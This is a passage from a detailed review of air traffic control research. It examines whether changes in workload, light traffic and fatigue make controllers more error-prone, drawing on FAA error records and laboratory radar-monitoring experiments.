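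For years nobody could settle this question, because labour agreements prevented the FAA from releasing records of ordinary stints, even to researchers. Bailey eventually obtained the 2006 records for the six en route centres with the most errors that year. They covered 290 errors and 1,397,206 stints averaging 55 minutes. The table combines Bailey's ten-minute intervals into longer ones. A controller who left partway through a ten-minute interval counts as having worked all of it.

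| Minutes on position | Errors | Share of errors | Share of working time | Errors per 100,000 ten-minute intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 95 | 33% | 34% | 3.6 |
| 20–40 | 86 | 30% | 28% | 3.9 |
| 40–60 | 49 | 17% | 20% | 3.1 |
| 60–80 | 41 | 14% | 11% | 4.6 |
| Over 80 | 19 | 7% | 8% | 3.0 |

The first 20 minutes of a stint had 33 per cent of the errors and 34 per cent of the working time. Errors cluster early because every stint includes those minutes, and many stints are short.

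The error rate was highest between 60 and 80 minutes, and Bailey speculated that mental fatigue could be the cause. That period had 41 errors, compared with about 32 expected at the average rate, and the difference could well be due to chance.

Bailey also estimated that handovers might explain 14 of the 52 errors in the first ten minutes, because the error rate fell from 0.004 per cent in the first ten minutes to 0.003 per cent in the next ten. Without rounding the rates, the difference is only four or five errors. Bailey noted an equally large and unexplained rise between the second and third intervals. The report also puts the chance of an error at four in 100,000 each time a controller signs on. This figure, which Darby repeats, is the chance for each ten-minute interval. The chance for each stint is about 21 in 100,000, or one in 4,800.

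These data don't rule out a risk at handover. Bailey had no record of how much traffic the controllers had at each point in their stints. If controllers prefer to hand over in a lull, as EUROCONTROL advises, their first minutes would be quieter than the rest. An equal error rate would then mean they made more errors relative to their traffic in those minutes. The average also combines controllers who took over during a rush with those who took over a nearly empty sector. Lowry and colleagues had suggested that early errors might come from taking over at busy times. Schroeder and colleagues found some evidence against this, because the amount of traffic in the error reports was about the same however long the controller had been on position.

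### How a change in load could lead to an error

Controllers talk about "getting the picture", which means knowing where the aircraft are, where they are going and what has to happen next. *En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough, 2008) uses a model developed by EUROCONTROL researchers to describe how an incoming controller builds this picture. The controller recalls how the sector normally looks, checks for recent changes such as closed airspace, and then watches the radar and the colleague at work. From the briefing that follows, the incoming controller has to work out the colleague's plan, including actions still to come, such as a turn that one aircraft will need in the next ten minutes. The controller then projects the traffic forward and looks for conflicts that the colleague didn't mention before taking over.

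A controller who knows the sector well can skip the middle of this process and rely on a feel for the traffic, which usually works. But if the outgoing controller had planned a turn and the incoming one doesn't know why it matters, a conflict may develop with neither controller working to resolve it. The outgoing controller is supposed to stay and watch, but generally does so for less than 30 seconds.

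Error reports contain little evidence about how often this happens. Investigators listed the handover briefing as a cause in 455 of the 1,965 en route errors that Bailey and colleagues examined, from June 2001 to June 2004. Only 21 per cent of those 455 errors happened in the first ten minutes after the handover, even though a bad briefing should do most of its harm early. Investigators had recorded what was wrong with the briefing in only 30 cases, and a panel of experienced controllers who read the written accounts raised this to 37. Slightly more than half of those 37 errors happened in the first ten minutes. In that period, failing to use information from the briefing was almost twice as common as receiving an incomplete briefing. The controllers who failed to use the information had heard what they needed to know but hadn't made it part of their picture. This fits the model, but the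 evidence comes from only 37 of the 1,965 errors.

A controller who is already on position has a mental picture of the traffic but must add each new aircraft to it. A sudden rise in traffic leaves less time to do this, and the controller's working habits may not change as quickly as the traffic does. In a quiet sector, a controller can finish dealing with one pilot's request before looking at anything else. If the controller keeps working that way as traffic builds, unanswered calls and unchecked aircraft accumulate. After a rush, a controller could instead keep giving each aircraft only a quick glance, even though there is time to look longer.

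Controllers may also ask for help too late, as at Überlingen, because quiet hours lead them to expect to cope. The handover to the colleague who then arrives differs from a routine one. Bailey and colleagues distinguish routine replacements from handovers meant to reduce a colleague's workload, and handovers under time pressure from those without it. They found that different human factors mattered in each, and that the standard briefing checklist was not enough to establish the incoming controller's state of mind.

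### What happens to people in the laboratory

A 1993 review for the National Research Council, by Beverly Huey and Christopher Wickens, identified changes in workload as an important gap in research. Before then, psychologists had mostly studied performance at a constant workload, though bus drivers, controllers and soldiers rarely work at one steady level. Experimenters have since tested both increases and decreases in workload, with contradictory results.

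*Effect of Workload History on Task Performance* (Cox-Fuenzalida, 2007) reports an experiment in which 198 students listened to strings of digits and pressed a key whenever they heard an odd, an even and an odd digit in a row. Each three-minute trial contained ten such sequences, among 225 digits at high load or 90 at low load. The load dropped without warning in half of the conditions and rose without warning in the other half. Performance fell immediately after a sudden drop. It did not fall immediately after a sudden rise, but over a longer period students in both conditions became slower and less accurate. In a follow-up experiment, students who worked at a constant load showed no such decline, so tiredness was probably not the cause.

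Three older experiments that Cox-Fuenzalida reviews also found an immediate loss after a drop in load, but the researchers explained it differently. Cumming and Croft (1973) thought that people accept more mistakes as a task gets harder and don't notice when it becomes easier again. Goldberg and Stewart (1980) tested this by giving people a visual cue to each change. Performance still suffered, and they proposed that the busy period had overloaded short-term memory. M. L. Matthews (1986) then found the same loss in a task that made little demand on memory, but it lasted a minute at most. Matthews thought people kept using the strategies they had needed when they were busy.

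Cox-Fuenzalida favoured another explanation, in which people use the easier period to recover, which leaves them less attention for the task. She also criticised the older experiments for giving people no practice, or too much of it, and for their poor baselines. If her explanation is right, a controller might be at some risk in the minutes after a rush even without feeling relaxed or bored.

Other researchers found the opposite pattern. Krulewitz, Warm and Wohl (1975) found that people doing a watch-keeping task improved when the rate of events changed from fast to slow and got worse when it changed from slow to fast. In a 1995 experiment by Moroney, Warm and Dember, only the change from slow to fast impaired performance. Cox-Fuenzalida, Beeler and Sohl (2006), in *Workload History Effects*, found that sudden changes in either direction impaired the performance of 149 students on a memory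 task.

A change in load can even help. In *Transitions Between Low and High Levels of Mental Workload can Improve Multitasking* (2020), Devlin, Moacdieh and colleagues had 21 students supervise simulated drones for four 15-minute sessions. The main task was to spot targets in up to 16 video feeds, but students also had to steer drones around no-fly zones, fix fuel leaks and answer chat messages. The load stayed low, stayed high, rose gradually or rose suddenly. Students were faster and more accurate when the load rose than when it stayed constant, and it made little difference how quickly it rose. Devlin and colleagues suggest that a change prompts people to reassess how much effort the work needs.

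Earlier research has not settled the question. Their review cites nine experiments in which changes in load worsened performance, improved it or made no difference, and it lists five of the nine under two of those outcomes. Results vary with the task, whether the load rises or falls, and whether performance is compared with that under a constant low or a constant high load.

These experiments are only loosely relevant to a radar room. Even the low load in Cox-Fuenzalida's task was a digit every two seconds, far busier than a sector with three aircraft. The students had no way to prepare for a change, whereas controllers can usually see traffic coming. Any carry-over from the earlier load may also be brief, as *Matthews* found and as *Hysteresis in mental workload and task performance* (2016) concluded from measurements of effort and performance during the task. An effect that lasts a minute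 or two could cause an error, but it couldn't account for the many errors in moderate traffic.

### Retired controllers in a simulator

Edwards, Gabets and colleagues tested this question in *Task Demand Variation in Air Traffic Control*. Eight retired controllers with 22 to 31 years of experience worked a simulated sector that fed arrivals into Phoenix. Each 90-minute run had three 20-minute periods of steady traffic, with ten minutes of gradual change after each. Traffic went from high to low to high in some runs and from low to high to low in others. The controllers rated their workload every three minutes on a scale from 1 to 6.

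| Order of traffic | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, low, high | 3.67 | 2.87 | 3.85 |
| Low, high, low | 2.78 | 4.06 | 3.33 |

In the runs that began and ended with low traffic, the controllers rated that traffic at 2.78 at the start and 3.33 after the busy period. In the other runs, they rated the same low traffic at only 2.87, although it also followed a busy period. The main difference is that the rating of 3.33 came after an hour of work and the rating of 2.87 after half an hour, so time on task may matter more than any carry-over from the rush. Ratings of fatigue also rose significantly in the runs that began and ended with low traffic, but not in the others.

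Controllers found busy traffic hardest (4.06) when it followed a quiet start, which gives some support to the idea that a rise from low load is demanding. But they didn't deliver aircraft any later in the busy period than in the quiet one before it. Arrivals averaged 10.5 seconds late in the quiet period, 9.9 in the busy period and 7.5 at the end, and these differences were not significant.

Edwards, Martin and colleagues (2017) analysed the same simulation again in *The relationship between workload and performance in air traffic control* and reached a less reassuring conclusion about the last quiet period, which followed a rush. Controllers were supposed to deliver each arrival within 30 seconds of its scheduled time, but the average deviation in that period went above 30 seconds at two points. The delays also varied much more than in the quiet period at the start, with a standard deviation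 of 16.4 seconds against about 10. The two papers probably differ because the earlier one let early and late arrivals cancel out, while the later one appears to have counted the size of each deviation.

The retired controllers' timing became less consistent in quiet traffic after a rush. Edwards and colleagues suggest that fatigue or time on task was the reason. They also note that each run had planned conflicts in its last half hour, and that the controllers may have let their timing slip to deal with them. But the first half hour of those runs had just as many planned conflicts, so the conflicts alone don't explain the difference.

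When software detected and resolved the conflicts, the ratings followed the same pattern, but more weakly. The rise in rated workload between the two quiet periods was no longer significant, and the controllers' timing was about as good as without the software.

Edwards and colleagues measured delays because busy controllers protect separation first and let efficiency slip, so lapses should cause delays before they cause errors. A few seconds of extra delay may be an early sign of trouble, or it may mean that the controllers were correctly putting separation first. The changes in traffic were also gradual and expected. The controllers' workload ratings began to rise slightly before the traffic did, presumably because they expected the increase. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about how controllers would handle a sudden emergency on a quiet night.

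## Why might too little work make a controller less reliable?

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why hours of light traffic might harm a controller's performance, even without a sudden change in demand. Attention may become depleted or wander, the capacity for attention may shrink, or controllers may take less care because the job looks easy. Each explanation implies a different pattern of errors. Controllers on quiet night shifts may also do worse simply because they are tired.

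### Watching for something that rarely happens

Research on vigilance began with wartime radar. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* recounts that Norman Mackworth noticed radar operators detected fewer targets the longer they watched. To study the problem, he built a blank clock face with a single pointer that moved one small step every second. Observers had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which it did twelve times each half hour at irregular intervals. In a two-hour session, they missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26 per cent in the second, and the rate changed little after that. Detection did not decline when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

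One explanation for the decline is resource depletion, the idea that watching is hard work that uses up attention faster than the observer can renew it. If so, the decline should be steeper when the task is harder, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites several experiments in which it was. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes others in which accuracy fell faster when people also had to hold information in memory.

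The rival explanation is that watching demands too little, so people begin to respond automatically and their thoughts drift. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* tests a theory that combines the two explanations. In this theory, people gradually lose executive control, the ability to keep their mind on a chosen task, and their attention then drifts. The study found that vigilance and executive control declined together.

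Only the mind-wandering explanation clearly supports the idea of underload. A controller with three aircraft has few pairs to compare and little to remember, so attention should run down more slowly than with twelve. Depletion could still be a problem if the controller searched a nearly empty screen as hard as a full one, but few people would.

Both explanations predict that errors become more frequent as a stint on position goes on. Bailey's records from 2006 showed no steady rise, but they combine busy and quiet stints. Ordinary control work is also less monotonous than Mackworth's clock test, because controllers talk to pilots and accept aircraft from neighbouring sectors. A controller handling one or two aircraft in the small hours works in conditions much closer to those of the test.

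### Attention that shrinks to fit the task

Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed in 2002 that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little. Under their theory of malleable attentional resources, the person copes well as long as the task stays easy but has less attention to draw on if it suddenly becomes hard.

Young and Stanton tested this in a driving simulator in which automation controlled the car's speed, its steering, both or neither. Drivers were also to compare rotated figures on a separate display, but only when they had time. When automation took over the steering, drivers gave fewer correct answers per second spent looking at the display. Young and Stanton took this as a sign that the drivers' capacity had shrunk.

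Drivers with plenty of time might also have looked at the figures longer because they had no reason to hurry. They would then get fewer answers right per second without any loss of capacity. To rule this out, experimenters would need to raise the demand suddenly and see whether people who had been underloaded coped worse than those who had been moderately busy.

Studies of changing workload give the theory little support. Students in Cox-Fuenzalida's experiment did not get worse immediately after a sudden rise in load, and students who supervised Devlin's simulated drones did better when the load rose than when it stayed constant. Among real controllers, Lowry's small sample had half as many errors before the traffic peak as after it, although the theory implies that errors should be more likely as traffic builds up. None of these studies measured capacity directly, and the students' periods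 of low load were much shorter than a night shift.

### Relaxed standards

People may also keep their full capacity but choose to use less of it. Robert Hockey argued in 1997 that people adjust both how hard they try and what they will accept as good enough. A controller who judges the traffic to be easy may check less often or leave out a step, and nothing goes wrong unless the traffic is harder than it looks. A result from Mackworth's laboratory suggests that effort matters even when the task is only to watch. A telephone message halfway through a session, asking observers to do better, restored their performance for a while, which should not have happened if they had simply run out of attention.

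The most direct field evidence is a warning that EUROCONTROL issued in July 2005. SKYbrary, an online aviation safety encyclopedia, reproduces it in *Non-compliance with ATC Procedures in low traffic periods* (2022). A national or regional air traffic service provider had reported several cases of controllers "cutting corners" by skipping procedures when traffic was light and simple, although they knew the rules and appeared to be in full control.

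EUROCONTROL suggested that a sense of security led controllers to drop safeguards. They might believe they could watch the situation continuously, would have time to react, or could count on a colleague to step in. Some procedures also guard against combinations of events that almost never happen, so a controller can skip them for years without consequences. EUROCONTROL recommended explaining to controllers why each procedure exists, because skipping one removes a barrier that may matter if a radio fails or a pilot makes a mistake at the same moment.

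The same warning gives other explanations that don't involve underload. Controllers may skip steps to get the job done in busy periods, then keep the habit when traffic falls. The procedures may be badly designed, or managers may have let local customs replace them. The warning also gives no numbers. It doesn't report how many controllers were involved, whether any aircraft lost separation, or whether the same controllers followed the procedures in heavier traffic. It is evidence that this behaviour occurs in light traffic, but not that light traffic makes it more common.

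American research offers little to compare it with. Schroeder and colleagues found no study of operational errors that focused on deliberate disregard of procedures. They describe a 2001 study by Conner and Corker, who interviewed 109 controllers at facilities with high or low error rates. Controllers who had never had an error considered following procedures an important factor in errors, whereas those with several errors gave it the least weight. Controllers who care less about procedures may make more errors, but people who have made errors may also prefer to blame circumstances. The controllers with several errors did give more weight to the conditions they had worked in.

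Too little work could also lower a controller's standards over a longer period. SKYbrary's *Controller Workload* (2023) warns that a controller with too little to do may become bored and distracted, and that many such shifts in a row may lead to complacency. If so, traffic on the day of an error may matter less than traffic over the previous few months, which error reports don't record.

### The inverted U

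Textbooks often summarise underload and overload in a curve shaped like an upside-down U. Performance is poor when arousal, the general level of mental and bodily activation, is very low. It improves as arousal rises and falls again when arousal becomes too high. According to this model, a controller in light traffic has too little arousal and would do better with more aircraft.

The curve goes back to an experiment on mice that Robert Yerkes and John Dodson published in 1908. The mice had to learn to enter a white box and avoid a black one, where they received an electric shock. When the boxes were easy to tell apart, stronger shocks made the mice learn faster. When the boxes were harder to tell apart, the mice learned fastest with an intermediate shock. Yerkes and Dodson measured how quickly the mice learned. They didn't measure arousal or how well the mice performed a skill they already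 had. Psychologists including Donald Hebb turned the idea into a general relationship between arousal and performance in the 1950s.

Critics such as Rob Neiss, writing in 1988, objected that the inverted U is practically impossible to refute. If controllers do better when an experimenter gives them more aircraft, supporters can say they were to the left of the peak, and if they do worse, that they were to the right. If nothing changes, supporters can say the two conditions lie on opposite sides of the peak. They also hold that the peak moves to a lower level of arousal when a task is harder, which allows them to explain almost any remaining result. Measuring arousal separately would help, but heart rate, sweating and brain activity often give conflicting measures of it.

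Researchers could test the hypothesis by using at least three levels of traffic and predicting in advance where controllers would do best. Even then, a dip in performance at low traffic levels would fit mind-wandering and relaxed standards just as well, because the curve only describes a pattern. Low arousal also doesn't explain why people find watching tasks effortful, tiring and stressful, as *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out.

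In 1989 Peter Hancock and Joel Warm suggested a different shape, in which people adapt well across a wide range of demands and performance drops only near the two extremes. Murphy and Shapiro's figures look more like this than like a peak, since the error rate per pair of aircraft was only slightly higher with ten aircraft than with four. But Hancock and Warm's model would put the drop from too little work in the quietest sectors, where the fitted curve could not have shown it.

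### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation implies for a controller. The predictions about errors are inferences from the theories, since most of the theories come from laboratory tasks. Tiredness is included because it is an alternative to all the other explanations.

| Explanation | Time on position | Number of aircraft | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource depletion | Errors increase with time, faster when the traffic is demanding | More errors with many aircraft | Conflict noticed late or not at all |
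| Mind-wandering | Errors increase with time, faster when the traffic is monotonous | More errors with few aircraft and few radio calls | Conflict missed, or a pilot's mistake accepted automatically |
| Shrinking capacity | Little effect once demand has been low for a while | Few errors while traffic stays light, more when it suddenly rises | Slow or incomplete response to new traffic |
| Relaxed standards | No steady increase within a stint, but a possible increase over months of easy shifts | More errors whenever the traffic seems easy | Skipped check or procedure |
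| Inverted U | Depends on how arousal changes | More errors at both extremes | None in particular |
| Tiredness | Errors increase with hours awake and towards early morning | No direct effect, though light traffic makes it harder to stay awake | Slow reaction, forgotten entry, falling asleep |

The FAA's files can't establish whether too little work makes controllers less reliable, because aircraft count, time on position and time of day tend to change together. The cause of each error ought to be more informative.

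### Lapses of attention in 79 errors

*Validation of the JANUS Technique* (Pounds and Isaac, 2003) describes a joint FAA–EUROCONTROL attempt to find out what controllers were thinking when they made errors. The American part covered 79 errors between December 2001 and August 2002, 64 of them at en route centres. Researchers visited the facilities and interviewed the controllers who had made the errors, all of them volunteers, and their colleagues and managers. In more than three-quarters of the interviews, the person could first watch a replay of the incident.

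The researchers divided each error into critical points, the steps at which something went wrong, and identified 117 of these in interviews with the responsible controllers. Perception and vigilance played a part in 41 per cent of the points, planning and decision-making in 49 per cent, memory in 15 per cent and carrying out an action in 10 per cent. These are shares of the critical points, not of the 79 errors, and more than one factor could apply to the same point. Schroeder and colleagues report that other estimates of the share of errors related to perception and vigilance range from 27 to 72 per cent, and attribute the spread to differences in the type of data and the period studied.

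Perception and vigilance were clearly important, but that isn't evidence of underload. A controller may overlook an aircraft while daydreaming or while dealing with five other problems, and both errors fall in the same category. Pounds and Isaac don't give the categories separately for light and heavy traffic. The larger share for planning and decision-making also suggests that at many of the points the controller was paying attention but made a poor choice, which might reflect relaxed standards or simply a misjudgement.

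In the European part of the project, trained investigators used the method to analyse the same seven incidents separately. They agreed reasonably well on what a controller had done wrong, but less well as the categories became more detailed. They agreed least on the underlying psychological process, which an investigator would have to identify to tell mind-wandering from mental exhaustion and so compare the theories.

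### Quiet traffic and tiredness

Traffic is lightest at the hours when people are sleepiest. Many controllers also start their midnight shift after a short sleep, as the Lexington controller did. An excess of errors on quiet nights could therefore come from tiredness, low workload or both. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* distinguishes three kinds of fatigue in drivers: sleep-related fatigue from too little sleep, active fatigue from sustained hard work, and passive fatigue from monotony. Passive fatigue is an effect of underload, so a controller who feels tired after a quiet hour doesn't necessarily need sleep.

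Della Rocco (1999), in *The Role of Shiftwork and Fatigue in Air Traffic Control Operational Errors*, looked for effects of shift work in FAA reports of 3,222 errors and deviations at en route centres and approach facilities from 1988 to early 1994. About 80 per cent happened between 8 a.m. and 7 p.m. Errors were less frequent in the second half of a shift and on the fifth day of the working week, when many controllers had their midnight shift. Tiredness alone would produce the opposite pattern, but traffic was also much lighter on midnight shifts. Della Rocco had no usable figures for traffic by time of day, so she couldn't calculate whether the risk of error at night was higher relative to traffic.

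The kinds of fault differed, however. The table compares the midnight errors with Schroeder and Nye's 290 en route cases from 1985 to 1988, which involved unusually few aircraft for the centre and could have happened at any hour.

| Fault | Unusually few aircraft, 1985–88 | Midnight shift, 1988–94 | Other shifts, 1988–94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data posting | 16% | 37% | 15–20% |
| Radar display | 49% | 33% | 46–56% |
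| Coordination | 42% | 41% | 34–41% |
| Communication | 31% | 17% | 21–31% |

If midnight errors were simply light-traffic errors, the first two columns should be similar. The coordination figures are, but data-posting faults (mistakes in computer entries and flight strips) were more than twice as common at night. Della Rocco thought these might reflect reduced alertness, which would point to tiredness rather than low aircraft counts. But working back from the percentages gives only 70 midnight errors, 26 of them with a data-posting fault. A controller working alone at night also makes entries that an assistant might make during the day, and so has more chances to make such mistakes.

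A later NASA study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Schedule Changes for Air Traffic Service (ATS) Providers* (Orasanu, Parke and colleagues, 2012), measured tiredness more directly. It surveyed 3,268 air traffic staff in 2010 and monitored the sleep of 211 controllers for two weeks. The controllers slept for an average of 3.25 hours before a midnight shift. The FAA had commissioned the study but refused to release it for years. Insurance Journal's *Study on Air Traffic Controllers’ Chronic Fatigue Kept Secret* describes a draft that the Associated Press obtained, and the final report became public in August 2015.

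In the survey, 61 per cent had caught themselves about to doze off at work in the previous year. The figure was 71 per cent for people who worked midnight shifts and 53 per cent for those who didn't, so sleepiness was also common in the daytime. About 18 per cent had been involved in an operational error or a similar event that year, and 56 per cent of them thought their own fatigue had contributed. That share may be too high, because the questionnaire was about fatigue and staff who were worried about it may have been more likely to reply.

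The survey also supports the idea of underload. For most stints of between half an hour and an hour and a half, controllers felt less sharp after light traffic than after a rush. They were also more likely to catch themselves about to doze off on breaks after light traffic. But light traffic seems to matter less than working through the night, since controllers felt less sharp at the end of a midnight shift than after a long stint without a break, whatever the traffic.

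Monitored controllers also took a five-minute reaction test three times per shift, pressing a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a handheld screen. They had fewer lapses after work they rated as more demanding, even when Orasanu and colleagues allowed for how far into the shift and working week they were. This is some of the best field evidence that low workload reduces alertness, because tired people might be expected to rate their work as harder, which would weaken the link.

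This evidence still doesn't separate the effects of low workload from those of the time of day. Orasanu and colleagues found no relationship between workload ratings and clock time, but they appear to have tested only for a straight-line trend from midnight to midnight, which could easily miss a dip in the early morning. Controllers also took the mid-shift and late-shift tests after a break, so the results don't show how alert they were while working. The tests measured how quickly controllers pressed a button, which is a very different task from noticing that two aircraft will meet in six minutes.

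The FAA changed its schedules and staffing between the data collection and the report's release, in response to the 2011 incidents of controllers sleeping on duty. FAA administrator Michael Huerta said in Claims Journal that controller fatigue had "improved quite dramatically" as a result, but he cited no new measurements.

Experiments can separate the effects of lack of sleep from those of low workload by changing how much controllers sleep and keeping the work the same. Flight Safety Foundation's *Effects of Napping on ATC Night-shift Performance* (2000) reports that, in an experiment with 65 controllers, a planned nap of 45 minutes or two hours made them more vigilant on simulated night shifts. Lack of sleep therefore impaired their vigilance, whether or not low workload did too. To measure the effect of low workload, researchers would need to vary the traffic among equally rested controllers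 at the same time of day.

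## How well do people detect conflicts on a quiet radar display?

Error reports from quiet nights can't separate the effects of light traffic from those of tiredness. Researchers can do so in a laboratory by giving people different numbers of aircraft at the same time of day and counting what they miss. If having too little to do makes people unreliable, those with few aircraft should miss more than those with many, or get worse faster during the session. In the FAA's experiments, people with many aircraft missed more, and they also showed the clearest decline over time.

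Starting in the 1970s, Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone of the FAA's Civil Aeromedical Institute in Oklahoma City tested people on a simulated radar display. A computer moved the aircraft, and participants watched for problems. The FAA did this work because it expected automation to turn controllers into monitors who rarely had to act.

### Four, eight or sixteen aircraft

Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone (1977), in *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, had 48 male students watch the display for two hours. A third of them had 4 aircraft on the screen, a third had 8 and a third had 16. Ten times every half hour, the altitude on one aircraft's label changed to 999, which stood for a malfunction that the computer had failed to detect. The students pressed a button when they saw it. If they didn't press it within a minute, the label went back to normal.

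The students took an average of 2.5 seconds to react with 4 aircraft, 3.7 seconds with 8 and 7.6 seconds with 16. Only the group with 16 aircraft became slower over the two hours. Their fastest reactions stayed about the same, but their slowest went from an average of 17 seconds in the first half hour to 23 in the last. They seem to have had longer lapses of attention rather than a general slowdown. The three groups together missed only one of 1,920 events.

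The students with few aircraft didn't look sleepier either. Electrodes around one eye showed that two of the 16 students with 4 aircraft briefly closed their eyes while they had an event to respond to, compared with four of those with 8 aircraft and six of those with 16 aircraft. Heart rate, body movement and the students' own ratings of boredom and fatigue changed by similar amounts in every group, but only the students with 16 aircraft became slower.

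Two older experiments reviewed by Thackray and colleagues gave different results on whether the number of symbols on the screen matters. Adams, Stenson and Humes (1961) had people watch 6 or 36 symbols for three hours, and reactions slowed by only about a second in both groups. Howell, Johnston and Goldstein (1966) used between 4 and 32 symbols. With 32 symbols and 36 events an hour, the average reaction time rose from 8 to 22 seconds in 100 minutes. That large slowdown disappeared when events were more frequent, which matters because events in a radar room are much rarer.

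Thackray and Touchstone (1985), in *The Effect of Visual Taskload on Critical Flicker Frequency (CFF) Change*, used a harder task than spotting a 999, and one closer to noticing that two aircraft will meet. Forty students spent two hours watching 8 or 16 aircraft move along two paths that never crossed. Six times an hour, three Xs replaced an altitude, which was easy to see. Twelve times an hour, two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude, which the students could find only by comparing the labels. They then had to decide whether the two were flying towards each other. Each event lasted 90 seconds unless the student responded sooner.

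The table gives the results for the harder events. The numbers of pairs and the overall shares of missed events are calculated from the design and the reported averages.

| | 8 aircraft | 16 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of aircraft sharing a path | 12 | 56 |
| Students who missed at least one event | 1 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Events missed over the session | 0.2% | about 9% |
| Longest detection time in each half hour, averaged over students | 14–22 seconds | 39–46 seconds |

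With 16 aircraft, the students missed about 5 per cent of the harder events in the first hour and 13 per cent in the second. With 8 aircraft, only one student missed one event. The students almost never missed the Xs in either condition.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a quiet screen makes people miss conflicts, but it doesn't show that the students with 8 aircraft stayed fully alert. They also took longer to find aircraft at the same altitude as the session went on, and their times rose roughly in parallel with the other group's. With so few labels to compare, a student could stop paying attention for half a minute and still find the pair within the 90 seconds allowed. The same lapse on the busier screen was more likely to end in a miss. Thackray and Touchstone make a similar point, that some of the missed events may have been very slow detections that the time limit cut off.

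The researchers also measured fatigue with a flickering light. The rate at which a flicker begins to look steady tends to fall when people are mentally tired. It fell by about one flash per second in the students who had watched 16 aircraft and didn't change significantly in those who had watched 8. Both groups, however, reported the same increase in drowsiness.

Other studies using this test have found results that look more like underload. Baschera and Grandjean (1979) gave people three versions of a repetitive task, and the flicker rate fell after the least and most demanding versions but not after the one in between. Weber and colleagues (1980) tried four versions of a similar task, and the rate fell in all of them, most in the hardest. People were drowsiest and most bored in the two easiest. So an undemanding task probably does make people sleepy, but in the radar experiments this sleepiness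 didn't lead to missed conflicts.

### Looking at the screen without noticing

A controller who misses a conflict might have stopped looking, or might have looked at both aircraft without comparing them. To find out which, the FAA team filmed 48 students doing the same two-hour task with 16 aircraft (Thackray and Touchstone, 1988, *An Evaluation of the Effects of High Visual Taskload*). The students missed 21 same-altitude events in the first hour (4 per cent) and 77 in the second (13 per cent). They took about 20 seconds to detect the others in the first half hour and more than 26 in the last.

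The film was usable for 40 of the 98 missed events. In 39 of these, the student's eyes were open and moving over the display for the whole 90 seconds. In the other, the student had looked away. The students also never missed the three Xs, which would have been very unlikely if they had stopped scanning.

Only the students' ability to pick out the pair declined in the second hour. They decided as quickly as before whether the pair was in conflict, made no more mistakes about it and moved the cursor as fast. Thackray and Touchstone compared the result with two of their earlier experiments and found that people slowed down more over time when an event took more thought to detect. They made this comparison afterwards, between different groups of students, but it suggests that simple signal-spotting tests underestimate how much conflict detection declines.

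A later experiment supports the idea of lapses. In *Maintaining Vigilance on a Simulated ATC Monitoring Task Across Repeated Sessions* (Schroeder, Touchstone and colleagues, 1994), 20 students did the task for two hours on each of three days, about a week apart. This time an alarm went off if they hadn't found a same-altitude pair within 26 seconds. On each day, the students let more pairs reach the alarm in the last half hour than in any earlier one. But when they found a pair before the alarm, they were as quick in the second hour as in the first, taking about 13 seconds in both hours on the first day. If they had been getting steadily slower, these times would have risen too.

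The students got better at finding the pairs from the first day to the third, but their performance still declined during each session. Practice therefore seems to improve performance at the start of a session without preventing the decline.

These lapses also happen on busier screens, and controllers rarely attribute them to a quiet screen in voluntary incident reports. Endsley and Rodgers describe a review by Jones and Endsley (1996) of 33 incidents in which controllers had lost track of the situation. In 17 of them, the controller had failed to look at available information. Nine of the 17 involved distraction by another task, three involved high workload and two involved poor vigilance. But people may be more willing to report distraction than boredom, and two cases are too few to say much about quiet traffic.

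### Unexpected aircraft

On 31 August 1986 an Aeromexico DC-9 and a small private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. The small aircraft had entered controlled airspace without contacting anyone, and the controller said he hadn't noticed it on his display. Thackray and Touchstone (1990), in *Effects of Monitoring under High and Low Taskload*, used this accident as the starting point for an experiment on how people detect unexpected aircraft.

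Sixty-four students watched 16 aircraft for two hours. Their main job was to find pairs at the same altitude before an alarm sounded. Half had 26 seconds to do this and half had 90, and they lost part of a $16 bonus if the alarm sounded more than once. They also had to watch for small triangles that represented unidentified light aircraft. Two appeared every half hour, among green dots of about the same size that represented radar clutter.

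Students with 26 seconds missed 14 per cent of the plain green triangles, and those with 90 seconds missed 3 per cent, although all of them were scanning the screen at the time. This again points to too much work as the problem, but the extra load came from time pressure and the threat of losing money, since the number of aircraft was the same in both conditions. Each figure rests on only eight students. They missed nine triangles in the 26-second condition and two in the 90-second condition, so one or two inattentive people could have produced much of the gap.

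In the 1994 experiment, the students also missed more triangles near the corners of the screen than near the centre, 22 compared with 5 over the three days. They improved with practice near the centre but hardly at all near the corners. A controller with a light load has time to search the edges, but the students' results suggest that people don't necessarily use spare time that way.

### Do working controllers have the same lapses?

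Students have no training in scanning a radar display, so their results might not apply to controllers. To check this, an FAA experiment by Thackray and Touchstone (1982), *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists (ATCS's) on a Laboratory Radar Monitoring Task*, tested 16 FAA Academy instructors who had worked as controllers for about 12 years on average. The instructors watched 16 aircraft for two hours and pressed a button whenever an altitude went above 55,000 feet or below 15,000, which happened 20 times an hour. The researchers compared them with 16 students who had done the same task in an earlier study.

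The controllers were faster than the students throughout and missed fewer events. Fourteen of the 16 controllers missed nothing and the other two missed one event each, whereas half the students missed at least one, including five who missed two to four. But both groups slowed by a similar amount in the last half hour. The researchers acknowledged that the slowdown was "not overly impressive" in seconds, but took it as a sign that alertness was falling.

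Controllers in Bailey's records worked an average of 55 minutes without a break. If professionals can hold their attention for 90 minutes in a dull laboratory task, most real stints end before the decline begins. But the controllers in the laboratory were looking for an easy signal, and their performance might have declined sooner if they had been comparing altitudes, as the students did in the later experiments.

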